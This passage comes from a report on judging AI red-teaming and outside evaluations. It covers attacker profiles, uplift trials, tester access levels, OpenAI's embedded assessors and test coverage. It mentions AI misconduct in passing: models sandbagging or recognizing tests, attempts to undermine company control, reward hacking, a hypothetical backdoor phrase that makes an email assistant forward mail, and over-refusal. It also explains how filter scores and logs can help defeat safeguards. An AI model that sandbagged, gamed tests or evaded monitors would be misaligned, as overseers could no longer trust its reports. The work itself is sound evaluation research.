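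- **Weakness:** what made the attack possible, which was insufficient safety training.
- **Impact:** what follows for the victim, such as losing money or having their identity stolen.

This was a proof of concept, so the last entry describes what could happen to a victim and not what did.

The team recommends starting with impact, the last item in the scheme, and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They ask what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model might help a novelist with a plot or summarize a patient's records, and a made-up detail is much more dangerous in the patient's summary. Testers who start with a favorite attack may show that it works without finding any important harm.

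The scheme doesn't require testers to specify the skill, money or time of the "actor", so a "scammer" could be a teenager or a call center with 200 employees. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, offers a way to fill this gap. It rates an attacker on six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organization, equipment, money and time.

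Two of Zhang's examples show why one overall rating isn't enough. One is a radicalized microbiology researcher who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000, and can spend months on the project. The other is a group of five criminals who are good with AI and have at least $50,000, but know little about their target and want to be paid within a week. Both could be rated "moderately capable", even though they need different help from the AI. The researcher mostly needs help with planning, so the testers should have expertise in biology. The criminals need the AI to supply knowledge they lack, so testers should check how well it does that.

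The evidence behind Zhang's tiers is uneven. For the money tiers, Zhang draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than about $50,000. The time tiers combine how long terrorists planned their attacks with how long hackers stayed undetected inside a network, and Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an operation. The six headings are probably more useful than the exact boundaries between tiers.

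### An hour or six months

A curious novice with an hour to spare and a group of ten professionals with $1 million and six months might both want the email assistant to leak a customer's mail. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale for people who might steal an AI company's secrets, which runs from one person with several days and $1,000 to a thousand people with years and $1 billion. The group of ten resembles the middle level. The novice belongs at the lowest level, which also includes anyone less capable than the one person with $1,000.

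If each professional works 160 hours a month, the group has 9,600 hours. The company's ten testers spent two weeks on the assistant, or about 800 hours, which is 800 times the novice's time but only a twelfth of the group's. If the leak takes about 2,000 hours of skilled work to find, the testers find nothing, the novice almost certainly fails, and the group succeeds in its second month. The company's clean result was good evidence about novices but very weak evidence about the group.

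The figures are invented, and hours aren't fully interchangeable, because 800 novices with an hour each can't replace one expert with 800 hours. But the gap in time is realistic. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examined the instructions for published exercises and found that human testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks. Feffer and colleagues found two cases in which companies allowed much more time, with red teaming lasting six or seven months before release.

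*AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that AI companies can generally hire teams to test their defenses against criminal groups, but that no common standard exists for imitating attacks by the most capable states. It warns that companies often give such teams too few resources or restrict what they may attack, which can create a false sense of security.

If ten professionals fail to break a system in six months, a beginner will probably fail in an hour, whereas a beginner's failure is weaker evidence about the professionals. There are two exceptions to the first inference. Professionals looking for clever attacks may miss a harmful response that an ordinary user would get by asking a clumsy question. Novices can also copy other people's attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums, and the professionals may themselves find and publish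 an attack later. The threat model should therefore specify whether the attacker can use other people's work.

Developers often describe attackers vaguely. Zhang compared how twelve companies' safety frameworks, as of April 2026, describe the people who might misuse their models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Magic, a developer of coding models, described an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Two developers can therefore both report a low risk while assuming different attackers. Feffer and colleagues found that research papers differ just as much. Some assume that an attacker can only type prompts, while others assume that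 the attacker can tamper with the training data.

### Disputed and agreed harms

Feffer and colleagues sorted their 104 papers by type of risk, based on whether people agree about the harm. They call a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about how to define it or how serious it is. Hate speech is an example, as are bloody images and answers to "how to build a bomb?", which some people would accept in some contexts. A risk is "consentive" if people agree that the output is unacceptable in any context. Examples include leaking private information, revealing training data and writing material for phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. Feffer and colleagues describe the two types as ends of a spectrum.

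Feffer and colleagues counted 69 papers only on disputed harms, 19 only on agreed ones, 14 on both and 2 on neither. About 80% of the papers at least partly addressed disputed harms, and about 32% at least partly addressed agreed ones. They thought researchers were spending "undue effort" on output that may be acceptable in some settings, which took attention away from output that is acceptable in none. They also pointed out that efforts to prevent disputed harms can make models overcautious, and cited research in which models refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

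The counts may exaggerate the imbalance. According to a footnote in the same paper, researchers often ask how to build a bomb because developers have promised that their models won't answer. Getting an answer shows that the safeguard is brittle, even if nobody is worried about the answer itself. The same brittleness might let someone extract private data, so we can probably learn something about agreed harms from some of the 69 papers too. The agreed category is also not entirely settled, since a company that trains its staff to recognize phishing might have a good reason to ask for a sample phishing message.

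A more serious objection is that disputed harms still hurt people. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse sets of red-teaming prompts. They argue that treating every threat as a malicious outsider sidelines harms such as racial stereotyping and prejudice against dialects. They cite research in which language models gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of Standard American English. If a hiring tool does this, an applicant can lose a job even if people disagree about how to define bias. Such disagreement doesn't justify skipping the test, though it is a good reason to write down a definition before testing starts.

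Common test sets define harm differently. According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, AdvBench treats an output as harmful if it violates the model's own safety rules, while HH-RLHF relies on the preferences of the people who compared the answers. Under the first approach, a developer could reduce violations by loosening the model's rules. Definitions can also depend on culture. Feffer and colleagues mention a Chinese benchmark that measures agreement with Chinese values, and the concern that other tests reflect the values of the English-speaking or Western world. A joke about a head of state could count as a violation in one test but not in another.

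A report should therefore state who wrote the definition and whether the people likely to suffer the harm had a say. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues write that affected communities are often absent from this work or have only a token role. All 22 of their interviewees had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The sample isn't representative of the field, but it suggests how narrow the group making these decisions can be.

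### Whether harmful text adds danger

A tester who gets a model to explain how to build a bomb has beaten the safeguard, but related information is already on Wikipedia, and the model's answer could be wrong or too difficult for the reader to follow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) accounts for what is already available by first using historical rates and past cases to estimate the risk without AI, then estimating how much AI adds.

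*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a 2026 framework by four MIT researchers, proposes measuring experimentally how much more people can do with AI. It compares at least three conditions:

1. People do a task with ordinary tools such as web search.
2. The AI does the task alone.
3. People do the task with the AI's help.

The uplift is the score of people working with the AI divided by the score of people working alone. If people score 20 alone and 50 with the AI, the uplift is 2.5. The AI's score by itself shows where the improvement comes from. If the AI scores 60 by itself, the people are lowering its score, and an attacker would do better to copy its answer.

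The ratio can mislead on its own, so readers also need the raw numbers. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% are both fivefold, but the second creates many more successful attackers. If nobody succeeds without the AI, any success with it makes the ratio infinite. The framework treats an infinite ratio as a warning that calls for the highest level of scrutiny, but in a small study it could mean that one person in twenty got lucky.

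Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and they need evidence that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one. Under the framework, studies should also be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be worrying, for example a fivefold one. Many earlier studies were much smaller than that, including one that compared only 15 teams.

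Laboratory results can differ greatly from what a model's answers suggest. In the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modeled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had leading AI models from mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

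That is an uplift of about 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A fivefold uplift is therefore very unlikely, but the AI could still have doubled the novices' chances. Hong and colleagues also found that the AI group tended to get further through the steps of each task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show.

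Novices did much better with AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions and coding tasks. Their accuracy was 4.16 times as high with AI, according to a comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Answering a question about a laboratory procedure is evidently much easier than carrying it out.

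Uplift is the wrong measure for some harms. A user in distress isn't trying to accomplish anything harmful, and neither is an employer with a biased hiring tool. In these cases it is more useful to compare the system's effect with what would have happened without it, such as a conversation with a friend or a decision by a human recruiter.

Good uplift studies are slow. In a post published by METR (2026), a research nonprofit, a researcher who helped set up the laboratory trial reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The researcher considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial cost about as much as leading biology benchmarks. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmark-based testing of new models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests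 predicting uplift from benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks and for cases where the forecast is worrying. The laboratory result is a reason to be careful with such predictions, because the models' benchmark scores had led most experts to expect a larger effect.

The trial also covered only novices. According to the METR post, studies of expert teams will probably be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. This kind of evidence will therefore be hardest to get about well-funded groups. For less extreme harms, a company can make a rough comparison cheaply by having some of its testers attempt the same task with a search engine and publishing both results.

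## Who did the testing, and what access did they have?

A company preparing for an attack by professional hackers needs testers with the same skills, so readers need to know who the testers were and how much of the system they could see. Readers also need to know whether the company could steer the work or withhold the results, because even testers with excellent access may have little freedom.

### Experts, crowds and language models

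In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, the testers were experts picked for the job, crowds, or language models. The experts worked in fields such as national security, healthcare and law. The crowds were people hired through online job platforms or attending a live event.

Crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and those at the live event could do only one, while two of the expert exercises lasted six or seven months. These figures are old, but the difference in incentives remains. Someone with 40 minutes to produce harmful output has good reason to try whatever is easiest, and some of the crowdworkers did, repeatedly returning to the same kind of harm.

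A thousand crowdsourced testers will give the email assistant requests its makers would never think of, and they can stand in for the hurried customer better than a security consultant can. But few of them could tell whether a chemical recipe would work.

Experts can recognize harmful outputs in their field, and companies usually gave them more time and computing power than other testers. But what they miss depends on who chose them. A company that hires five virologists will learn a lot about virus-related risks and probably very little about fraud.

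It also matters whether the experts work for the company. Employees know the system well, but Feffer and colleagues point out that they may never recommend drastic steps, such as blocking a release, that conflict with their employer's interests. Outsiders are more likely to recommend such steps but often have no power to enforce them. In a survey cited in the same study, 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories trying to build human-level AI should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Feffer and colleagues suggest mixed teams and some way of making the company disclose their recommendations.

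Language models can make far more attempts than people can, limited mainly by the number of prompts and the computing power. In the older exercises, the program that judged whether a reply was offensive had learned from existing collections of offensive chat, so it recognized only certain kinds. Developers now train much stronger attacking models, such as GPT-Red, but these still depend on accurate judging of the replies.

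Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that gave a crowd open-ended instructions and plenty of time. Such a crowd might explore more widely because its members would have less reason to pick easy targets. Experts would still have to assess the answers. A report should also include how the company paid its testers. Testers who earn a bonus for each harmful answer will probably collect many similar ones, while those on an hourly wage can spend an afternoon on something that may not work.

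### What the testers could see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the replies. With grey-box access, they can also see or change some of the model's inner workings. With white-box access, they can examine everything the model computes to produce an answer. Greater access helps testers miss fewer real flaws and raise fewer false alarms, but it also gives a careless or dishonest tester more to leak.

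Testers who use the public interface with an ordinary account can test only the released product with its safeguards in place, so they may miss abilities that a more skilled attacker could reach. This access creates no new security risk for the company, since anyone could get it.

**Higher usage limits** let testers send more requests than a public account allows. Without them, testers may not collect enough replies for a reliable result. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 in 500 chance of making the email assistant leak mail. A tester who can make only 250 attempts has a 0.998^250, or 61%, chance of never seeing a leak. With 5,000 attempts, that chance is below 1 in 20,000. Higher limits also let testers repeat a test to check whether a surprising result was a fluke. However, anyone who steals the tester's account gets the higher limits too.

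**Switching safeguards off** lets testers distinguish refusals from a lack of ability, which OpenAI couldn't do with GPT-6 Astra's answers on biological weapons. If testers can turn the filters on and off separately from the model's own refusals, they can also estimate how much protection the filters add. The security risk is that a malicious tester would have an assistant willing to help with a cyberattack.

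Testers who can fine-tune the model on their own examples may bring out abilities that stay hidden even without safeguards, and so get a better estimate of the most the model could do. This is especially useful when customers can fine-tune or download the model. When they can't, the result may be a false alarm about the product, because no customer could reproduce it. The testers' examples also become sensitive, since they would help an attacker bring out the same abilities in another copy of the model.

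**Filter scores and logs.** A filter often scores each message and blocks those above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block two disguised requests that score 0.98 and 0.52. A tester who learns only that the filter blocked both may abandon the second, although it nearly got through. Logs can keep testers from overrating an attack that wasn't blocked. If they show that a monitor flagged the attack, testers know that the company might still have caught the attacker.

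According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British institute AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their filters, along with filter scores and documented weaknesses. An attacker could use this material to defeat the filters.

The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and testers who can see these probabilities need far fewer replies to find rare harmful outputs. A harmful word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 might take thousands of replies to appear by chance, but testers can spot it at once from the probabilities. Someone who collects enough of these probabilities may also be able to work out the model's size and other design secrets.

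Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and customers often see only a summary. Testers who can read the full text may find that a model scored low because it held back rather than because it lacked ability, or that it behaved well because it recognized the test. Charnock and colleagues count access to this text as black-box access, which they think companies can offer while keeping strong security. The reasoning isn't a complete record of what produced the answer, though, so harmless reasoning is weaker evidence of safety than a suspicious passage is of a problem.

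**Internal documents and staff.** A list of past incidents helps testers decide where to look, and transcripts of the company's own tests may show that a reassuringly low score came from poor testing. METR once had only a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results.

Some problems appear only inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues its case a little too strongly here, since it was hoping to become an embedded evaluator itself. But its argument fits what OpenAI reported about the incident.

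The security risks are also broader than with access to a model alone. Transcripts may contain details about dangerous pathogens, and a person who evaluates several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them.

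White-box access is outside this sequence because it requires neither documents nor conversations with staff. Researchers have used it on openly available models to find harmful behavior that they had missed when they only sent requests and read replies. It's the riskiest kind of access to grant because it could help someone reconstruct parts of the model or steal it. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting testers run their analyses there.

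Extra access of one kind often can't make up for a lack of another. If someone has tampered with the training data so that the email assistant forwards all mail whenever it encounters a certain odd phrase, testers could read every document the company has and still not guess the phrase, but they might find signs of it by examining the model's inner workings. Testers also need time to use their access, since a thousand pages of internal reports are of little use to someone with only a few days to read them.

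### How much access the European code requires

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, but the code doesn't specify what access is appropriate. It mentions three standards a company might meet: best practice, the state of the art, and processes more innovative than either. Charnock and colleagues match each standard to a level of access.

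| Standard in the code | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Requests with safeguards on or off, written reasoning, versions from earlier in training | Standing instructions, tools, how well the filters perform, statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| State of the art | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities and filter responses | Also tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
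| More innovative | Also the model's inner workings and direct access to the filters | Also full internal reports, transcripts and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the results |

The table is one reading of the code, which Charnock and colleagues acknowledge is open to interpretation. They also had to infer normal practice from what companies had made public. The 20-day figure is more certain because the code itself gives it as appropriate for most evaluations.

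Actual tests have been much shorter. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and may find only the obvious flaws. A longer test causes delay, and the model may also change so much during those 20 days that the results no longer describe the version the company releases.

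They consider the middle row "clearly within reach" for leading companies today. That seems fair for model access, since companies have already provided most of it at one time or another. It is harder to judge for time, because as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

### Payment, scope and publication

Good access doesn't make testers independent. An employee may have full access and still be afraid to criticize the product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that companies usually grant outsiders access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The companies can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what is published.

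The most familiar problem is that the developer may be paying the testers. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would bring in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, and that no organization has a larger deployment of Anthropic's coding tool than Accenture. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source existed yet. Accenture's evaluators may do honest work, but a firm with that much at stake has a reason to go easy on its client, even if the client never asks it to.

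Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose financial ties and to observe a waiting period when they move between evaluating companies and working for them. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient evaluator. These measures would reduce conflicts of interest but not remove them, so Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay evaluators.

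Control over the scope is easier to overlook. If the email company hires consultants to test only whether the assistant writes scam letters, they can work honestly and never discover that it leaks mail. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should be able to choose their own measures and widen the investigation in response to what they find, and that the company should get a chance to correct factual errors.

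Companies have good reasons to hold some findings back. Publishing an attack before the company has fixed the flaw could help criminals, and trade secrets have nothing to do with whether the product is safe. But a company with the right to remove secrets can also use it to remove embarrassing findings. One safeguard is to let testers say publicly that something is missing and how it affects their conclusions.

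Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, which depend partly on how much the auditors have to take on trust. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest level, but could rule out serious deception at the highest. The top two levels aren't yet technically or organizationally possible, so even a very good outside assessment still depends partly on trusting what the company says.

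### When companies and evaluators think outside testing is enough

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the characteristic they are testing. Where relevant, they should also get the system's standing instructions, information about its training, the company's earlier test results and any known vulnerabilities. The forum recommends fine-tuning access when customers can fine-tune the model.

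Tying access to the claim is sensible, since a chat window may be enough to test a claim about refusals but not one about the model's abilities. However, AEF-1 covers working conditions, so an evaluation can satisfy it and still either find that a product is very unsafe or miss the danger.

Developers describe the role of outsiders more cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, says outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply expertise that a company lacks. They can support both stages of a company's own risk assessment: testing what a model can do, then testing whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI likewise says outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation".

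The Frontier Model Forum recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" and treats them as a complement to internal work. This is reasonable for a minor update, where another month of testing might add little. But it also leaves much of the decision to the company, which may be least eager for outside testing when it expects bad results.

Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for their income, but they still need permission to test unreleased models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the institutes' work on dangerous capabilities and biological safeguards led to concrete improvements in the company's systems. That gives OpenAI a reason to keep inviting them, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary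 arrangement or offer less time for testing. Because access to one model doesn't guarantee AISI access to the next, a system card should state whether AISI tested that model or only an earlier one.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On September 12, 2026, after details of the Hugging Face incident had come out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". According to Constantin, they would get desks, badges and laptops at OpenAI, and the right to publish what they found.

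Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants them to attack its safeguards with grey-box access and to examine its safety cases, including whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. At that point OpenAI had not named any assessors or set terms of access, and said only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work.

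OpenAI named the four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them, and check whether anyone would notice. METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models. As of January, Charnock and colleagues had not seen outsiders do this kind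 of white-box work on a closed model.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of access. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses internally to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, at least one unreleased, along with the models' full written reasoning and many transcripts of earlier tests.

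Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public report could therefore omit its most worrying finding, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report.

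Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo Research finds no other evidence, it can't report the lapse. It can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. This restriction protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also makes employees less useful as sources.

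Critics mainly complain that OpenAI has delivered much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have a very narrow scope and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

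OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

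The critics are right that OpenAI has fallen short of its promise. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it has no obvious reason to understate that access. The lack of a standard might explain why the first contracts are cautious, but Altman knew there was no standard when he made the promise. Still, the pilots go well beyond a week with a finished model. Mowshowitz, who agrees that OpenAI has fallen short, welcomes the pilots as valuable, voluntary work with credible partners.

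The four arrangements also differ in how independent they are. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it shouldn't carry the same weight as an assessment written for the public.

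Time is another limitation. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if assessors get too few resources or their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

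Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, using AEF-1 to describe its working conditions. This information will make a favorable report much easier to judge. For example, if OpenAI refuses to share the transcripts from a test, readers will know that Transluce had less evidence for its good opinion of that test.

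## How much of the possible ground was covered?

Skilled, independent testers with good access can still leave most of a system unexamined. Coverage is the share of relevant risks, attack types, languages and uses that their testing reached. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), red teaming mainly aims at a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". In practice, Feffer and colleagues found, red teams seem to know that they won't explore all of it. Readers therefore need to know which parts they did explore, along at least seven dimensions:

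- Kinds of harm. The email assistant could write scam letters, leak mail or leave a doctor's warning out of a summary, and a test for one reveals little about the others.
- Families of attack. A family is a group of attacks that work in the same general way, such as inventing a fictional setting or hiding instructions in a document.
- Languages. Most red-teaming prompt sets are in English, according to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe a Chinese test set that exposed weaknesses the English-centered sets had missed.
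- Media. The system may accept text, images or voice, and its safeguards may work better for one than for another.
- Length of conversation. A model that refuses in its first reply may give in by its twentieth.
- Tools. Each mailbox, calendar or browser gives an attacker another place to hide instructions and the system another way to do damage.
- Groups of users. If no prompt reflects the concerns of teenagers or migrants, harms to them may go unnoticed.

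Writing style can matter too. *ASTRAL* (2025), a method for generating safety tests automatically, also varies style, for example with slang, technical terms or misspellings, because small changes in wording or tone can greatly change the results.

### 600 attempts and 480 combinations

Suppose the company behind the email assistant lists eight harms, five attack families, four languages and three interfaces (website, phone app and voice). That makes 480 combinations (8 × 5 × 4 × 3). One of them is a request for a scam letter, framed as fiction, in Spanish, by voice. The company reports 600 attempts, which could cover every combination at least once.

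Of the 600 attempts, 420 went to two of the eight harms. The other six harms have 60 combinations each, or 360 in total, and only 180 attempts were left to cover them. Even if the testers never repeated a combination, at least 180 would remain untested. If they chose from the 360 at random, they would repeat some and leave about 218 untested. More attempts on the first two harms wouldn't change either figure.

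Software testers often plan their tests around combinations of a few factors at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of a chosen size that appear in a test set. The company could require every pair to appear at least once, such as each harm in each language and each attack family on each interface. There are 143 such pairs, and 40 well-chosen attempts can cover them all. These attempts could still miss a leak that occurs only when hidden instructions are given in Spanish by voice. One attempt per pair is also very few, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Still, this method takes few attempts and ensures that every harm is tested at least once in every language.

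Even a large automated search can have this kind of gap. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a program that attacks AI agents by pairing nine categories of risk with twelve attack strategies, which gives 108 possible pairs. Its first 500 successful attacks included every category and every strategy, but in one of two test settings they included only a little over 65 of the pairs, or about 60%. Saying that all risks and strategies were covered would have been true but misleading. These figures count only successes, so the program may have tried some of the missing pairs and failed. A report should give both attempts and successes so that readers can distinguish attacks that failed from attacks that were never tried.

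Coverage percentages also depend on how the list was drawn up. If the company merged its eight harms into four, it would have 240 combinations, and the same 600 attempts would usually cover a larger share of them. A harm that nobody thought of doesn't lower the percentage. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a coverage score that counts how many of six threat categories an attacking program triggers, so the program can get the maximum score with one success in each. The paper sensibly reports novelty and severity separately.

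Not all combinations deserve equal effort. If nearly all customers write in English, accidents will mostly happen in English, so the company can reasonably test that language more. But an attacker can pick whichever language the company tested least.

### Where the attempts pile up

The 420 attempts on two harms are a hypothetical example, but real testers also concentrate their attempts. In an early Anthropic exercise, crowdworkers kept returning to easy harms. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks from that exercise, but Feffer and colleagues warn that areas that are harder to attack may have remained completely untested.

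Testers also have favorite methods. In a red-teaming challenge analyzed in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51% of the adversarial dialogues relied on impersonation or fictional scenarios. A different family of methods had the highest success rate, 17.2%, so popularity was a poor guide to how well a method worked.

Attempts can also cluster around hard targets. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges at Crucible, a public site where people practice attacking language models. The hardest challenge, with a success rate of 0.03%, drew 55,201 attempts, about 26% of the total. A single user made 37,698 attempts. People who attack models for sport may enjoy a hard problem more than paid workers do when they have 40 minutes to fill. In both cases, readers can learn little from the total number of attempts about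 how evenly the testers spread them.

Testers' instructions also affect coverage. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* simulated this by rewriting five real sets of instructions to name different harms in more or less detail. The same attacking program followed each version against five models, producing 20,812 usable results. The kind of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the model under attack. Changing the harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model.

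More successful attacks didn't always mean a better search for serious harm. Against one well-guarded model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the attacker was told to seek physical harm in general, but only 5.3% did when it was told to seek instructions for making a particular poison. A company that reported only the 13.9% would show a higher success rate but provide less evidence about the poison. The researchers conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". They tested only three kinds of harm and used one program to judge the answers, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The general pattern also held when they repeated the work with a stronger attacking model.

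Standard prompt sets are narrow too. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another common set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries that people had sent chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another 3.1 to 3.5 times as closely as they resembled the real queries. AdvBench and HarmBench also overlapped, so passing both is less reassuring than passing two sets with no overlap would be.

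However, Kaur's real queries were ordinary, and an attack naturally looks different from a request for a recipe, so the prompt sets could still be close to what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question. For the email assistant, the sets are therefore a poor substitute for the hurried customer's messages, and it is unknown how closely they resemble the scammer's.

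Near-copied prompts are another reason to distrust large totals. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and these tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If each template produces 25 prompts and their results have a modest correlation of 0.1, the correction divides the number of prompts by 3.4, so 600 prompts contain roughly as much information as 176 independent ones.

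### People and programs

Srivastava and colleagues say that manual red teaming is slow and expensive and can overlook whole types of attack, and they favor combining it with automation. Automated programs can try more attacks, but it is less clear whether they cover a broader range.

On Crucible, people who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand. Mulla and colleagues didn't assign anyone to either method, so those who wrote programs may have been more skilled or more persistent. When they succeeded, people working by hand were sometimes faster, by a factor of 5.2 on certain creative problems.

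*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) offers a closer comparison, in which human competitors and an automated search tried to break the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries at each. The contest was unequal, because up to several hundred people worked on a scenario while the search got a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The group probably did better partly because different people broke different scenarios.

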